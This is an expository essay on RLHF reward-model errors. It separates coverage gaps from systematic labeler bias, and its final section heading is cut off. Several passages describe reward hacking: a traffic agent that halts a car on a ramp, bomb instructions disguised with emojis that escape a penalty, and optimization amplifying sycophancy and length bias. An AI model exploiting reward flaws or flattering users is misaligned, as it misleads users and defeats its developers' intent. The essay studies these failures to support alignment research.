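# Reward errors from missing coverage and reward errors from wrong labels

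## The reward we want, the reward labels express and the reward a model learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which output in each pair they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or clear.

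A reward model can give a wrong score for two reasons. The output may be unlike anything people judged, so the score is an extrapolation. Or people may have judged many similar outputs but erred in a consistent direction, for instance by favoring answers that sound confident. Collecting more labels can correct the first kind of error, but if the labelers share a bias, more of their labels will only reinforce it in the reward model.

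### From a comparison to a trained system

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward answers that score well. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this approach, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often have a program check the answer instead of relying on human judgment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat such checks as a complement to RLHF because they work only where somebody can verify the output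 objectively, and even there they don't measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

Developers ask for comparisons because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked whether the model knew who the president of South Africa was. One system named Jacob Zuma, a former president. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was the position at its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The second answer won. The label records that choice but not the reason for it. The winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from a single pair which of these mattered. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and that both may be wrong.

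To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response to a prompt x has a reward r, and the chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

The log-odds of preferring A equal r(x, A) − r(x, B). The probability of preferring A is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when A's reward is one point higher, and 88 percent when it is two points higher. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

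The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding five points to every response's reward doesn't change any predicted choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore show how much better one response is than the other, but not how good either is. In the rest of the argument, an error in a reward means an error in such a difference.

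The formula also makes assumptions about people, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. It assumes that each response has one fixed underlying value, and that each labeler perceives that value plus a personal deviation and picks whichever response comes out higher. It also assumes that the differences between these deviations follow the same logistic distribution, centered on zero, for every pair. This last assumption needs the most care because if most labelers deviate in the same direction, say toward confident answers, the formula may fit their choices just as well, but the rewards will include the shared deviation.

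In the final step developers optimize the language model, which the field calls the policy. They look for the policy that maximizes

average learned reward − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the price of drifting. The exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give, multiplies the starting probability of each response by e raised to (learned reward / τ) and rescales. With τ at 0.5, a response that leads another by one point sees its odds against that other multiplied by e², or about 7.4. A point that comes from a flaw in the reward model counts exactly as much as a point that comes from quality. The penalty restrains the drift without stopping it, and the policy distribution, meaning the outputs that the optimized system produces, may come to include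 kinds of output that were rare or absent in the labeled data.

### Splitting the error in two

Liu and colleagues write the true value of a response as the learned reward plus an error term. A single term is enough to describe the error's effect, but it doesn't show what caused the error. To separate the causes, we need to distinguish the reward we want, the reward the labels express and the reward the model learns.

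The true reward, r\*, is how good an output is by the standard the designers intend. Nobody observes it directly. The learned reward, r̂, is the score that the trained reward model gives. The label-implied reward, r_L, is the reward that unlimited labels from the same labelers would imply for an input, meaning a prompt together with the response or responses to be judged. Its closest published counterpart is the "population optimal reward" in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which is the reward function that fits best when the exact probability of every preference is known and the function may take any shape.

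The label-implied reward depends on who the labelers are. Physicians' labels may imply a different reward for a medical answer than laypeople's labels. This reward is also defined for inputs that nobody has labeled, based on what the labelers would choose if asked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preferences this way, using the statistical methods for reasoning about how a patient would have fared under a treatment the patient never received. However, preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. A group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of rewards reproduces its choices and r_L is only the best available fit.

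With the three rewards in hand, the total error splits:

r̂ − r\* = (r̂ − r_L) + (r_L − r\*)

This is arithmetic and holds for any r_L. It is useful because the two gaps on the right respond differently to data. They can also have opposite signs, so a score may look right only because two errors cancel.

An input is covered if its kind has a real chance of appearing in the labeled data, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. On covered inputs, the gap between the learned reward and the reward the labels imply shrinks as labels accumulate, provided the reward model is flexible enough. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. If preferences vary smoothly with the features of the text, and training comes close to the best possible fit, the learned differences in reward converge to those behind the labels. Label mistakes with no consistent direction slow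 this convergence but do not prevent it, even in one of their worked cases where only 67.5 percent of labels pick the better response.

The theorem is good evidence that the gap closes, but it is a poor guide to how many labels that takes. The bound shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures how regular the preferences are and d is the number of dimensions in which the network represents a text. For LLaMA 7B, a small open language model, d is 4,096. If s were 10, a thousand times more data would lower the bound by less than 2 percent, and logarithmic factors would make the reduction even smaller. Developers train useful reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons, so the bound must be far too pessimistic for ordinary cases.

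The data do not constrain the gap on uncovered inputs. Training adds up a penalty over the comparisons in the dataset, so two reward models that agree on every labeled input get the same penalty even if they disagree widely elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and what the network learned before it saw any preferences. Its rewards on uncovered inputs may be accurate, but the labels provide no evidence that they are. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an error bound that applies when coverage is partial. The bound combines the reward model's error on its own training distribution with a coefficient for how far the policy has moved away from that distribution. The prompt part of the coefficient is the root mean square, over the labeled prompts, of the ratio of each prompt's frequency in use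 to its frequency in the labeled data. If one kind of prompt makes up 1 percent of the labeled data and half of actual use, that part comes to about 5. If that kind is missing from the labeled data, the ratio's denominator is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

The gap between the label-implied and the true reward does not depend on the amount of data, because r_L is defined with unlimited labels. Shapira and colleagues analyze this gap for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose that labelers favor the agreeing response on average, measured in log-odds, and that the Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices. The best-fitting reward then also favors agreement on average, even with infinite data and no limit on the model's flexibility, and even mild optimization against it makes the policy agree more often. The gap can also exist on inputs that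 the labels don't cover. If people would misjudge an output when shown it, the label-implied reward is wrong for that output, even if no one ever shows it to them.

### What "misspecification" means here

From here on, reward misspecification means the gap between the label-implied reward and the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any case where the reward used in training fails to rank outputs as the true reward would, so it also includes errors from missing coverage. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses it for objectives that designers chose badly, which can happen without any labelers. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the goal was a short average commute but the reward was average speed. The larger models learned to stop a car on the ramp permanently, because highway traffic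 then never had to slow down to let it in.

Statisticians use "misspecified" in yet another sense, for a class of models that contains no member matching the truth. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this problem in direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training raises the probability of the first to fit them and lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. This happens even with unlimited labels that faithfully reflect the true rewards. In the identity above, this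 failure is part of the gap between the learned reward and the label-implied reward, and it is why we added the proviso that the model be flexible enough.

The meaning of "misspecified" closest to the one used here comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a behavioral model misspecified when it assumes the wrong relationship between a person's preferences and their observed behavior. A developer makes this kind of mistake by treating a labeler's choice as only a judgment of quality when it was partly a response to tone.

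### An assistant with short answers and long reports

Suppose an assistant answers factual questions in a sentence or two. Each answer is correct or wrong, and confident or hedged, which makes four kinds. Labelers have compared many thousands of these answers, with every kind well represented and matched against every other, so we can separate the effect of a confident tone on the reward from the effect of correctness. The PRISM pair about South Africa was not enough to do that by itself. The designers want correct answers and do not want to reward a confident tone for its own sake.

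Later the developers deploy the same assistant as an agent that searches, reads for an hour and writes a twenty-page report. No labeler has judged such a report, but the reward model will still score it.

On the short answers, the learned reward is close to the one the labelers' choices imply. If the labelers let a confident tone make up for some factual mistakes, the reward model does too, and that error is misspecification as defined above. On the long reports, nobody knows what the score tracks. It might be accuracy, or it might be length, tidy headings or the confident tone that did well in short answers. Even if the model learned exactly what the labelers would have chosen, the score might still be wrong, because people who are swayed by confidence in two sentences may well be swayed by it over twenty pages, where a mistake is harder to find. The score of a long report can therefore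 contain both errors at once.

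## When labeled data cover an input

More labels can correct the score of a long report only if the labeled data include long reports or inputs that resemble them in relevant ways. Medical statisticians use a precise version of this condition when treatments were not assigned at random. It also applies to preference data, with the large complication that almost every text is unique.

### Overlap in hospital records and in preference data

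Suppose we want to learn from hospital records whether a drug speeds recovery. Doctors give it mostly to older patients, who recover slowly anyway, so we compare treated and untreated patients of the same age. This works only if the records include both treated and untreated patients at every age. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines positivity as the requirement that every combination of background variables found in the population has a nonzero probability of each treatment. Positivity fails for penicillin because doctors almost never give it to patients with a known allergy, so we can't learn from ordinary records how those patients would fare on it.

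Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference labeling as a study of this kind. The labeler takes the place of the patient, a prompt with two responses takes the place of the treatment, and the label is the outcome. We observe a labeler's choices only for the pairs that he or she saw. Three assumptions let us infer the rest:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the labeler would make on seeing that prompt and pair.
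- Unconfoundedness: which prompts and pairs a labeler sees has nothing to do with how that labeler would choose.
- Positivity: every prompt and pair has a nonzero probability of reaching a labeler.

Write L = 1 if a labeler prefers response y to response y′, and L = 0 otherwise. If the three assumptions hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of all labelers who would prefer y if they saw this pair. The right side is the share who did prefer it among those who saw the pair. The two shares are equal under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the labelers who saw the pair are no different on average from everyone else, so their choices can represent everyone's. Positivity ensures that some labelers saw the pair, since otherwise the right side is undefined. Consistency lets us read their choices off the recorded labels. The Bradley–Terry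 model then turns this share into a difference in reward. If 62 percent of labelers prefer a correct, hedged answer to a wrong, confident one, the difference is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

This recovers only the label-implied reward, because none of the assumptions requires labelers to choose well. The same holds for AI judges. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that favors long responses. Having it judge more examples makes the estimate of its biased scores more precise but does not remove the bias.

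Unconfoundedness often fails because users write the prompts whose answers they then judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. The resulting data show a preference for jargon on niche questions, but they don't show that laypeople would share it. Developers who know which users are experts can correct for this by analyzing experts and laypeople separately. Positivity must then hold within each group, so laypeople must have had some chance of judging answers to niche questions. Data alone usually can't show whether such assumptions hold. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that researchers have to justify them from theory and from what they know about the process under study.

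### Why coverage has to be about features

Positivity is of no practical use for exact texts. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 possible 40-token answers. A language model may assign each of them a tiny probability, so positivity can technically hold, but a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs will contain almost none of them.

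The difficulty is general. We trust a comparison of treated and untreated patients more when we match them on more variables, but each added variable makes matches harder to find. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that if overlap is to stay above a fixed minimum as the number of variables grows, the two groups must become nearly identical on average. Text is an extreme case because an answer's full wording determines whether it is confident or hedged, so a confident answer and a hedged one can never match word for word. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) presents a method that learns a condensed representation of the text, keeping the information needed to compare like with like and discarding enough of the rest to restore overlap.

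Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same idea to rewards. They assume that a set of features determines the reward, which they call latent sufficiency. Some features belong to the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, and others to the response, such as correctness, length and style. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of features, which we call feature-level overlap. If it does, and consistency and unconfoundedness hold as before, the expected preference for a new pair equals the average preference over labeled pairs with the same features. A reward model can therefore score a text that no labeler has seen.

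In our example, if labelers responded only to correctness and confidence, the labeled data would cover every short answer the assistant could write. The four kinds of answer make only 16 ordered pairs. But ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of response and more than a million ordered pairs. The Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of pairs that need to be compared, since comparing A with B and B with C also determines the difference between A and C. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient for identification but not necessary.

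Coverage also depends on the prompt's features. People want summaries to be more concise than stories, so a preference for brevity in summaries doesn't carry over to stories. We could ignore the prompt only if its effect on the reward were the same for every response, because it would then cancel out when we compare two responses.

Latent sufficiency is the most demanding of these assumptions. The reward model has to learn the relevant features from the texts and labels, and it may learn length when labelers were responding to completeness. A feature that plays no role in the labeled data can also matter for other inputs. For example, a twenty-page report may contradict on page 15 what it claimed on page 3, while a two-sentence answer has little room to contradict itself. If labelers would care about such contradictions, then labeled short answers don't cover long reports, no matter how many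 short answers there are.

### Two experiments with limited overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran their first experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and labeled each pair of responses by that formula, breaking ties at random. The labels therefore contained no systematic error. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed only in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The reward model, a small network on top of a frozen Llama-3-8B, received the texts and labels but not the scores.

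They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where one response was more truthful but the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Pairs that separate the features | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

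The second column is calculated from their formula, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes normally distributed leads, so the values here are approximate. At a correlation of 0.9, only about 2,150 of the 15,000 training pairs could help show which feature mattered more. In the other pairs, the same response led on both features, so any positive weights would explain the label.

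As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar data and by 6.7 on the opposed pairs, so an ordinary test on familiar data would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation accounts for only part of the 9.8-point gap in the last row. The gap is 4.8 points even at zero correlation, probably because opposed features leave the two rewards closer together and make the pairs harder to judge. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so using the dataset unmodified is close to the condition in the third row. In the discussion of hard cases, we return to whether errors from correlated features should count as missing coverage.

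The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset with one part that people judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differ considerably. An extended version adds synthetic labels for the missing judgments, such as the harmlessness of responses in the helpful part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the type of prompt matched the labeler's objective from half the time to always. They told the reward model which objective each label reflected.

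Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested three model designs. When prompt type and objective always matched in training, the models scored 64 to 68 percent on new matching pairs but only 53.5 to 54.9 percent on mismatched ones, where guessing would score 50. The most elaborate design had a separate output for each objective and a penalty that discouraged the network from encoding the type of prompt. It scored 58.9 percent on mismatched pairs when a tenth of the training pairs were mismatched, and 63.7 percent when half were. On this test, it did best of the three designs at every level that included some mismatched training pairs, but worst when there were none. A better design can therefore learn more from a few relevant labels, but it still needs some. Real developers would also find this harder, since they rarely know what objective a labeler had in mind.

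### Missing labels and rare labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the UltraFeedback result as a near-violation of positivity. Some pairs separate the two features even at a correlation of 0.9, so unlimited data would reveal the right weights. When prompt type and objective always match, as in the most extreme version of the HH-RLHF experiment, the violation is probably strict. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general result about strict violations. If an action never occurs in certain contexts, and we assume nothing that links its effects there to observable effects, then two worlds in which the action has different effects can produce exactly the same data. More samples from the same source don't help. We need either an assumption that justifies extrapolating or new data in which the action occurs in those contexts.

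More data do help with a near-violation, but the amount needed can be impractical. Estimating a preference share to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 comparisons. If the relevant kind of pair makes up 1 percent of the labeled data, we need about 38,500 labels in total. If it makes up one in 10,000, we need about 3.85 million. Fewer labels can be enough if the reward model generalizes from related kinds of pair, but its accuracy then depends on how closely they are related.

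In a finite dataset, a strict violation and a near-violation can look the same. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 people in one group received a treatment. If nobody in that group could have gone untreated, no sample will show what would have happened to them without the treatment. But if 1 percent of the group do go untreated, a sample of 15 will still include no untreated person 86 percent of the time. We need background knowledge to tell which case we are in. For the long reports, we know that developers collected the labels before the assistant wrote any reports, so the violation is strict for whole reports, but it may not be strict for their features.

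A statistical model can fill such gaps if we accept its assumptions, for instance that two variables act independently of each other. Flexible machine learning also needs assumptions. Zivich and colleagues consider a random forest, which makes predictions by sorting cases into small groups. When each group must contain at least ten people, the forest gives reasonable estimates for their example. With a minimum of five, it can estimate a probability of exactly zero, and the calculation fails because it divides by that probability. The larger minimum works because it makes the forest use data from neighboring cases, which assumes that those cases are similar.

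### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

The coverage an input needs also depends on how often the optimized system will produce it. A rare kind of answer does little harm if it stays rare. Reinforcement learning theorists therefore compare the policy's distribution with that of the labeled data. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, note that several fields measure this under different names, including positivity in causal inference and concentrability in reinforcement learning.

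Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage through the ratio

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, which produced the labeled responses and from which RLHF starts. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant C for every response and every policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on a single response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With 10^188 possible answers, C would have to be at least 10^188. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes uniform bounds of this type as standard in the theory of RLHF, and makes its own more plausible by considering only policies near the reference model.

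Song and colleagues' partial coverage condition is similar, but it limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. The limit is always finite, but it can be very large. A policy at a KL divergence of 1 that produces some response 10 percent of the time may be producing it 22,000 times as often as the reference model did. They guarantee that the loss in performance from RLHF is at most proportional to this limit times the reward model's typical error on the labeled distribution. With a limit of 22,000 and a typical error of 0.1, that guarantee is too loose to be useful.

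They use an example with three responses to show what can go wrong without global coverage. The reference model produces only the first two, so no label involves the third. For a numerical case, suppose the reference model produces each of the first two half the time, both have a true reward of zero, and the KL coefficient τ is 1. The best policy is then to copy the reference model. Now train a policy by direct preference optimization, where the implied reward for each response is the logarithm of π/π_ref. Suppose these implied rewards are 0.1 too low for both labeled responses. This small error leaves the comparison between the two exactly right, but the policy now gives each of them a probability of 0.5 × e^−0.1, or 45.2 percent, and the remaining 9.5 percent goes to the third response. Because the reference model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective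 falls to minus infinity.

A separate reward model has no more information about the third response. A score of −5, 0 or 1,000 would fit the labels equally well. If the reference model never produces the response, the KL penalty keeps the policy from using it at any finite score. But language models rarely give a text zero probability. Suppose the reference model produces the third response 0.1 percent of the time and it never appears in the labeled data. If the reward model scores it 5 and the other responses 0, the optimized policy produces it 13 percent of the time. With a score of 10, that rises to 96 percent.

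Song and colleagues therefore assume that the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The KL divergence of the optimized policy is then at most 2R′/τ, and partial coverage suffices for their guarantee. With scores clipped at 2, the third response in our example would appear no more than 0.7 percent of the time, although its score would still be arbitrary.

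Song and colleagues also show how shared features can reveal the rewards of unlabeled responses. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The second response lies halfway between the other two. If labelers put it one point above the first, the third must be two points above the first, even though nobody labeled it. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues generated labels for only 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both RLHF and direct preference optimization still raised the best response's probability. When the researchers removed the shared features, direct preference optimization raised the average probability of the unlabeled responses without any evidence that they were good.

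This is a geometric version of feature-level overlap. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies such weighted sums in a simpler setting, where the true reward of each response is available. If the features in the data vary in every direction, enough prompts determine the weights exactly. Otherwise, the weights can't be identified exactly, but the policy can still perform well if the part of the features that the data miss shrinks as the dataset grows.

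For long outputs, a probability ratio for exact texts is nearly useless. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences multiply. Chen and colleagues show that if the steps are independent and alike, the mean squared ratio grows exponentially with length. This mean square is the square of the coverage coefficient in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. If the mean square is 1.01 for one token, it is about 1.5 for a 40-token answer and about 10^56 for a twenty-page report of 13,000 tokens. Any useful claim that labeled data cover long reports will therefore have to rest on shared features.

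### Low training error and high regret

Giving every input nonzero probability is still not enough in practice. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) examines when a reward model with low average error leads to a policy with low regret, which measures how far the policy falls short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper defines a data distribution as safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to regret below a chosen limit L. Error is measured against the true reward, so the problem arises even when the labels are perfect.

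If every input has a positive probability, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. But the ε in their guarantee shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest input, and they show that it could be larger by at most a factor of √2. If a system gives one answer and stops, the rarest input has a probability of one in a million, and we accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Nobody could verify an error that small with a realistic test set.

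For a fixed ε, a labeled distribution is unsafe if there is a bad policy whose outputs make up less than ε of it. A reward model could be right everywhere except on those outputs, which it scores highest of all. Its average error would stay below ε, but a policy optimized against it would produce those outputs. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalize instructions for building a bomb. It might still reward the same instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space, because training data hardly ever contain such text.

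Labeling more examples of one odd style leaves the other styles uncovered. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two share any outputs, at least one policy's outputs must make up less than ε of the data, so no data distribution is safe. When ε is 0.01, just over a hundred such styles are enough. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has a bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' guarantee, which becomes very weak when the policy can greatly increase the probability of a rare answer.

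These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error and disastrous consequences exists, but not that training would produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models did better than the worst case, since their accuracy on poorly covered pairs fell toward chance but not below it. But those pairs came from a fixed test set, whereas optimization favors the outputs the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates most. A reward model that is no worse than chance on average can therefore still do serious damage.

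## When labels are systematically wrong

The training data covers the assistant's short answers well, but the labels on those answers can still be wrong. Collecting more labels would average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that consistently lean in one direction.

### Mistakes with and without a direction

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic error. Random error comes from ambiguous texts or inconsistent judgment and varies unpredictably from item to item. Systematic error departs consistently from the intended standard, as when a language model annotating texts keeps misclassifying the same topics.

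Shifts in labelers' judgment can cause either random or systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labelers whose judgment shifts with their state, for instance under stress. If the shifts are independent and centered on a stable preference, they act like extra noise, and collecting more labels reduces their effect. But if working conditions push most labelers the same way over a long period, averaging more labels doesn't remove the shift, even when no labeler influences another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and don't show that it happens, but averaging wouldn't remove a shared shift from any other cause either.

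Random mistakes do affect the reward. Suppose labelers prefer response A with probability P, and slips of attention reverse each label with probability ε. The share of labels that favor A is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If P is 90 percent and slips reverse one label in five, the share falls to 74 percent and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this. But as long as ε is below one half, the preferred response stays ahead, and pairs with larger true leads still have larger measured leads. A developer who knows ε can solve the formula for P.

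*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly reversed labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, the chosen response's average lead over the rejected one halved when 16 percent of the labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33 percent. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by less than a percentage point with 10 percent of the labels reversed.

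Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it largely intact. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of damage. Mistakes on close pairs are also the hardest to repair. In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no method could undo them, although the paper's own method found most reversals of very clear preferences.

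A reward model can still learn to score responses by length when its training labels are pure noise. With half the labels reversed, Wu's data contained no information about which response people preferred, yet the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

### A preference that labelers get backwards

Suppose labelers compare a correct, hedged answer with a wrong, confident one. If they judged by the true reward, they would choose the correct answer 90 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.20. But the confident tone sways them, and they choose the correct answer only 40 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The label-implied reward therefore ranks the wrong answer higher, and the error in the log-odds is 2.60. These numbers are invented, and how much real labelers favor confident answers is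 an empirical question.

With n labels, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(n × 0.4 × 0.6). For 100 labels that is 0.20, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.81 to −0.01. For 10,000 labels it is 0.02, and the interval runs from −0.45 to −0.37. More labels therefore narrow the interval around the wrong value. The true value is 13 standard errors from the estimate with 100 labels and more than 120 with 10,000. The developers could not detect the error from the labels alone, because they would see the same narrow interval around −0.41 if people really did prefer the wrong answer.

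Suppose the assistant starts by giving each answer half the time, and the developers optimize it against this reward with a KL penalty. If the strength of optimization is β (1/τ in the earlier notation), optimization multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.41β), or 1.5^β. The table compares this with the results if the labels were faithful, or if random slips had reversed one in five.

| Labels | Choose the correct answer | Log-odds | Wrong answer's share at β = 1 | Wrong answer's share at β = 5 |
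|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the true reward | 90% | +2.20 | 10% | 0.002% |
| One in five reversed at random | 74% | +1.05 | 26% | 0.5% |
| Swayed by tone | 40% | −0.41 | 60% | 88% |

Stronger optimization almost makes up for the random mistakes, because the reward still favors the correct answer. With the systematic error, the same increase in optimization raises the wrong answer's share from 60 to 88 percent.

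The contrast is even sharper for best-of-N selection, in which developers draw N answers from the model and keep the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. With N = 4, the randomly corrupted reward selects a wrong answer only if all four are wrong, which happens 6 percent of the time. The reward swayed by tone selects a wrong answer if any of the four is wrong, which happens 94 percent of the time.

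### When optimization amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g equal 1 for responses that have some unwanted property and 0 for the rest. After optimization at strength β against a reward r, the share of responses with the property changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. The share rises exactly when responses with the property have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the others. In our example at β = 1, e^(βr) is 1.5 for the wrong answer and 1 for the correct one. The covariance is 0.125 and the average is 1.25, so the share rises by 0.10, from 50 to 60 percent.

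The change also depends on how often the starting model shows the property. If the assistant initially gives the wrong answer only 1 percent of the time, the same reward raises that to 1.5 percent at β = 1 and to 7 percent at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization has little to amplify when the model is confident in its own knowledge.

To connect this to the labelers, they look at sycophancy, where a response either agrees with a user's mistaken belief or corrects it. Only a comparison between an agreeing response y₁ and a correcting response y₀ shows directly how labelers weigh agreement against correction. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds over such pairs:

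B = E[ln(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))]

The earlier theorem shows that such a bias carries over to the learned reward when the Bradley–Terry model fits and labels are unlimited. Its proof also shows that the average gap in reward equals B, and the same algebra works for any yes-or-no property. In our example, B is +0.41 for the wrong, confident answer.

Because B averages log-odds rather than wins, it can be negative even when labelers usually choose the agreeing response. Suppose 90 percent of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Labelers then choose the agreeing response in 54 percent of comparisons, but B is −0.09, because the large negative log-odds of the bad responses outweigh the small positive log-odds of the rest. Very mild optimization would then make the policy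 agree slightly less often.

Stronger optimization would reverse that. At β = 1, an even split between agreement and correction becomes 57 percent agreement, because optimization has by then nearly eliminated the very bad responses and favors the typical agreeing response over a correction. Shapira and colleagues give an example that changes in the opposite direction, in which a few corrections with very high rewards eventually outweigh the agreeing responses. The sign of B therefore predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. At higher strengths, predicting the direction requires the full distribution of rewards.

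The theorem also needs the Bradley–Terry model to fit. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses with circular preferences, where B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward favors correction by 0.07. They show that B still predicts whether the reward favors agreement or correction if B is large enough compared with the misfit. For example, if all the relevant probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, a B above 0.22 guarantees that the reward favors agreement.

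Labelers may reward answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes, so a dataset that represents both sides equally can still teach the reward model to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that this bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because a labeler who shares the mistake in the prompt will find an answer that agrees with it more convincing.

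### What the reward-model tests measure

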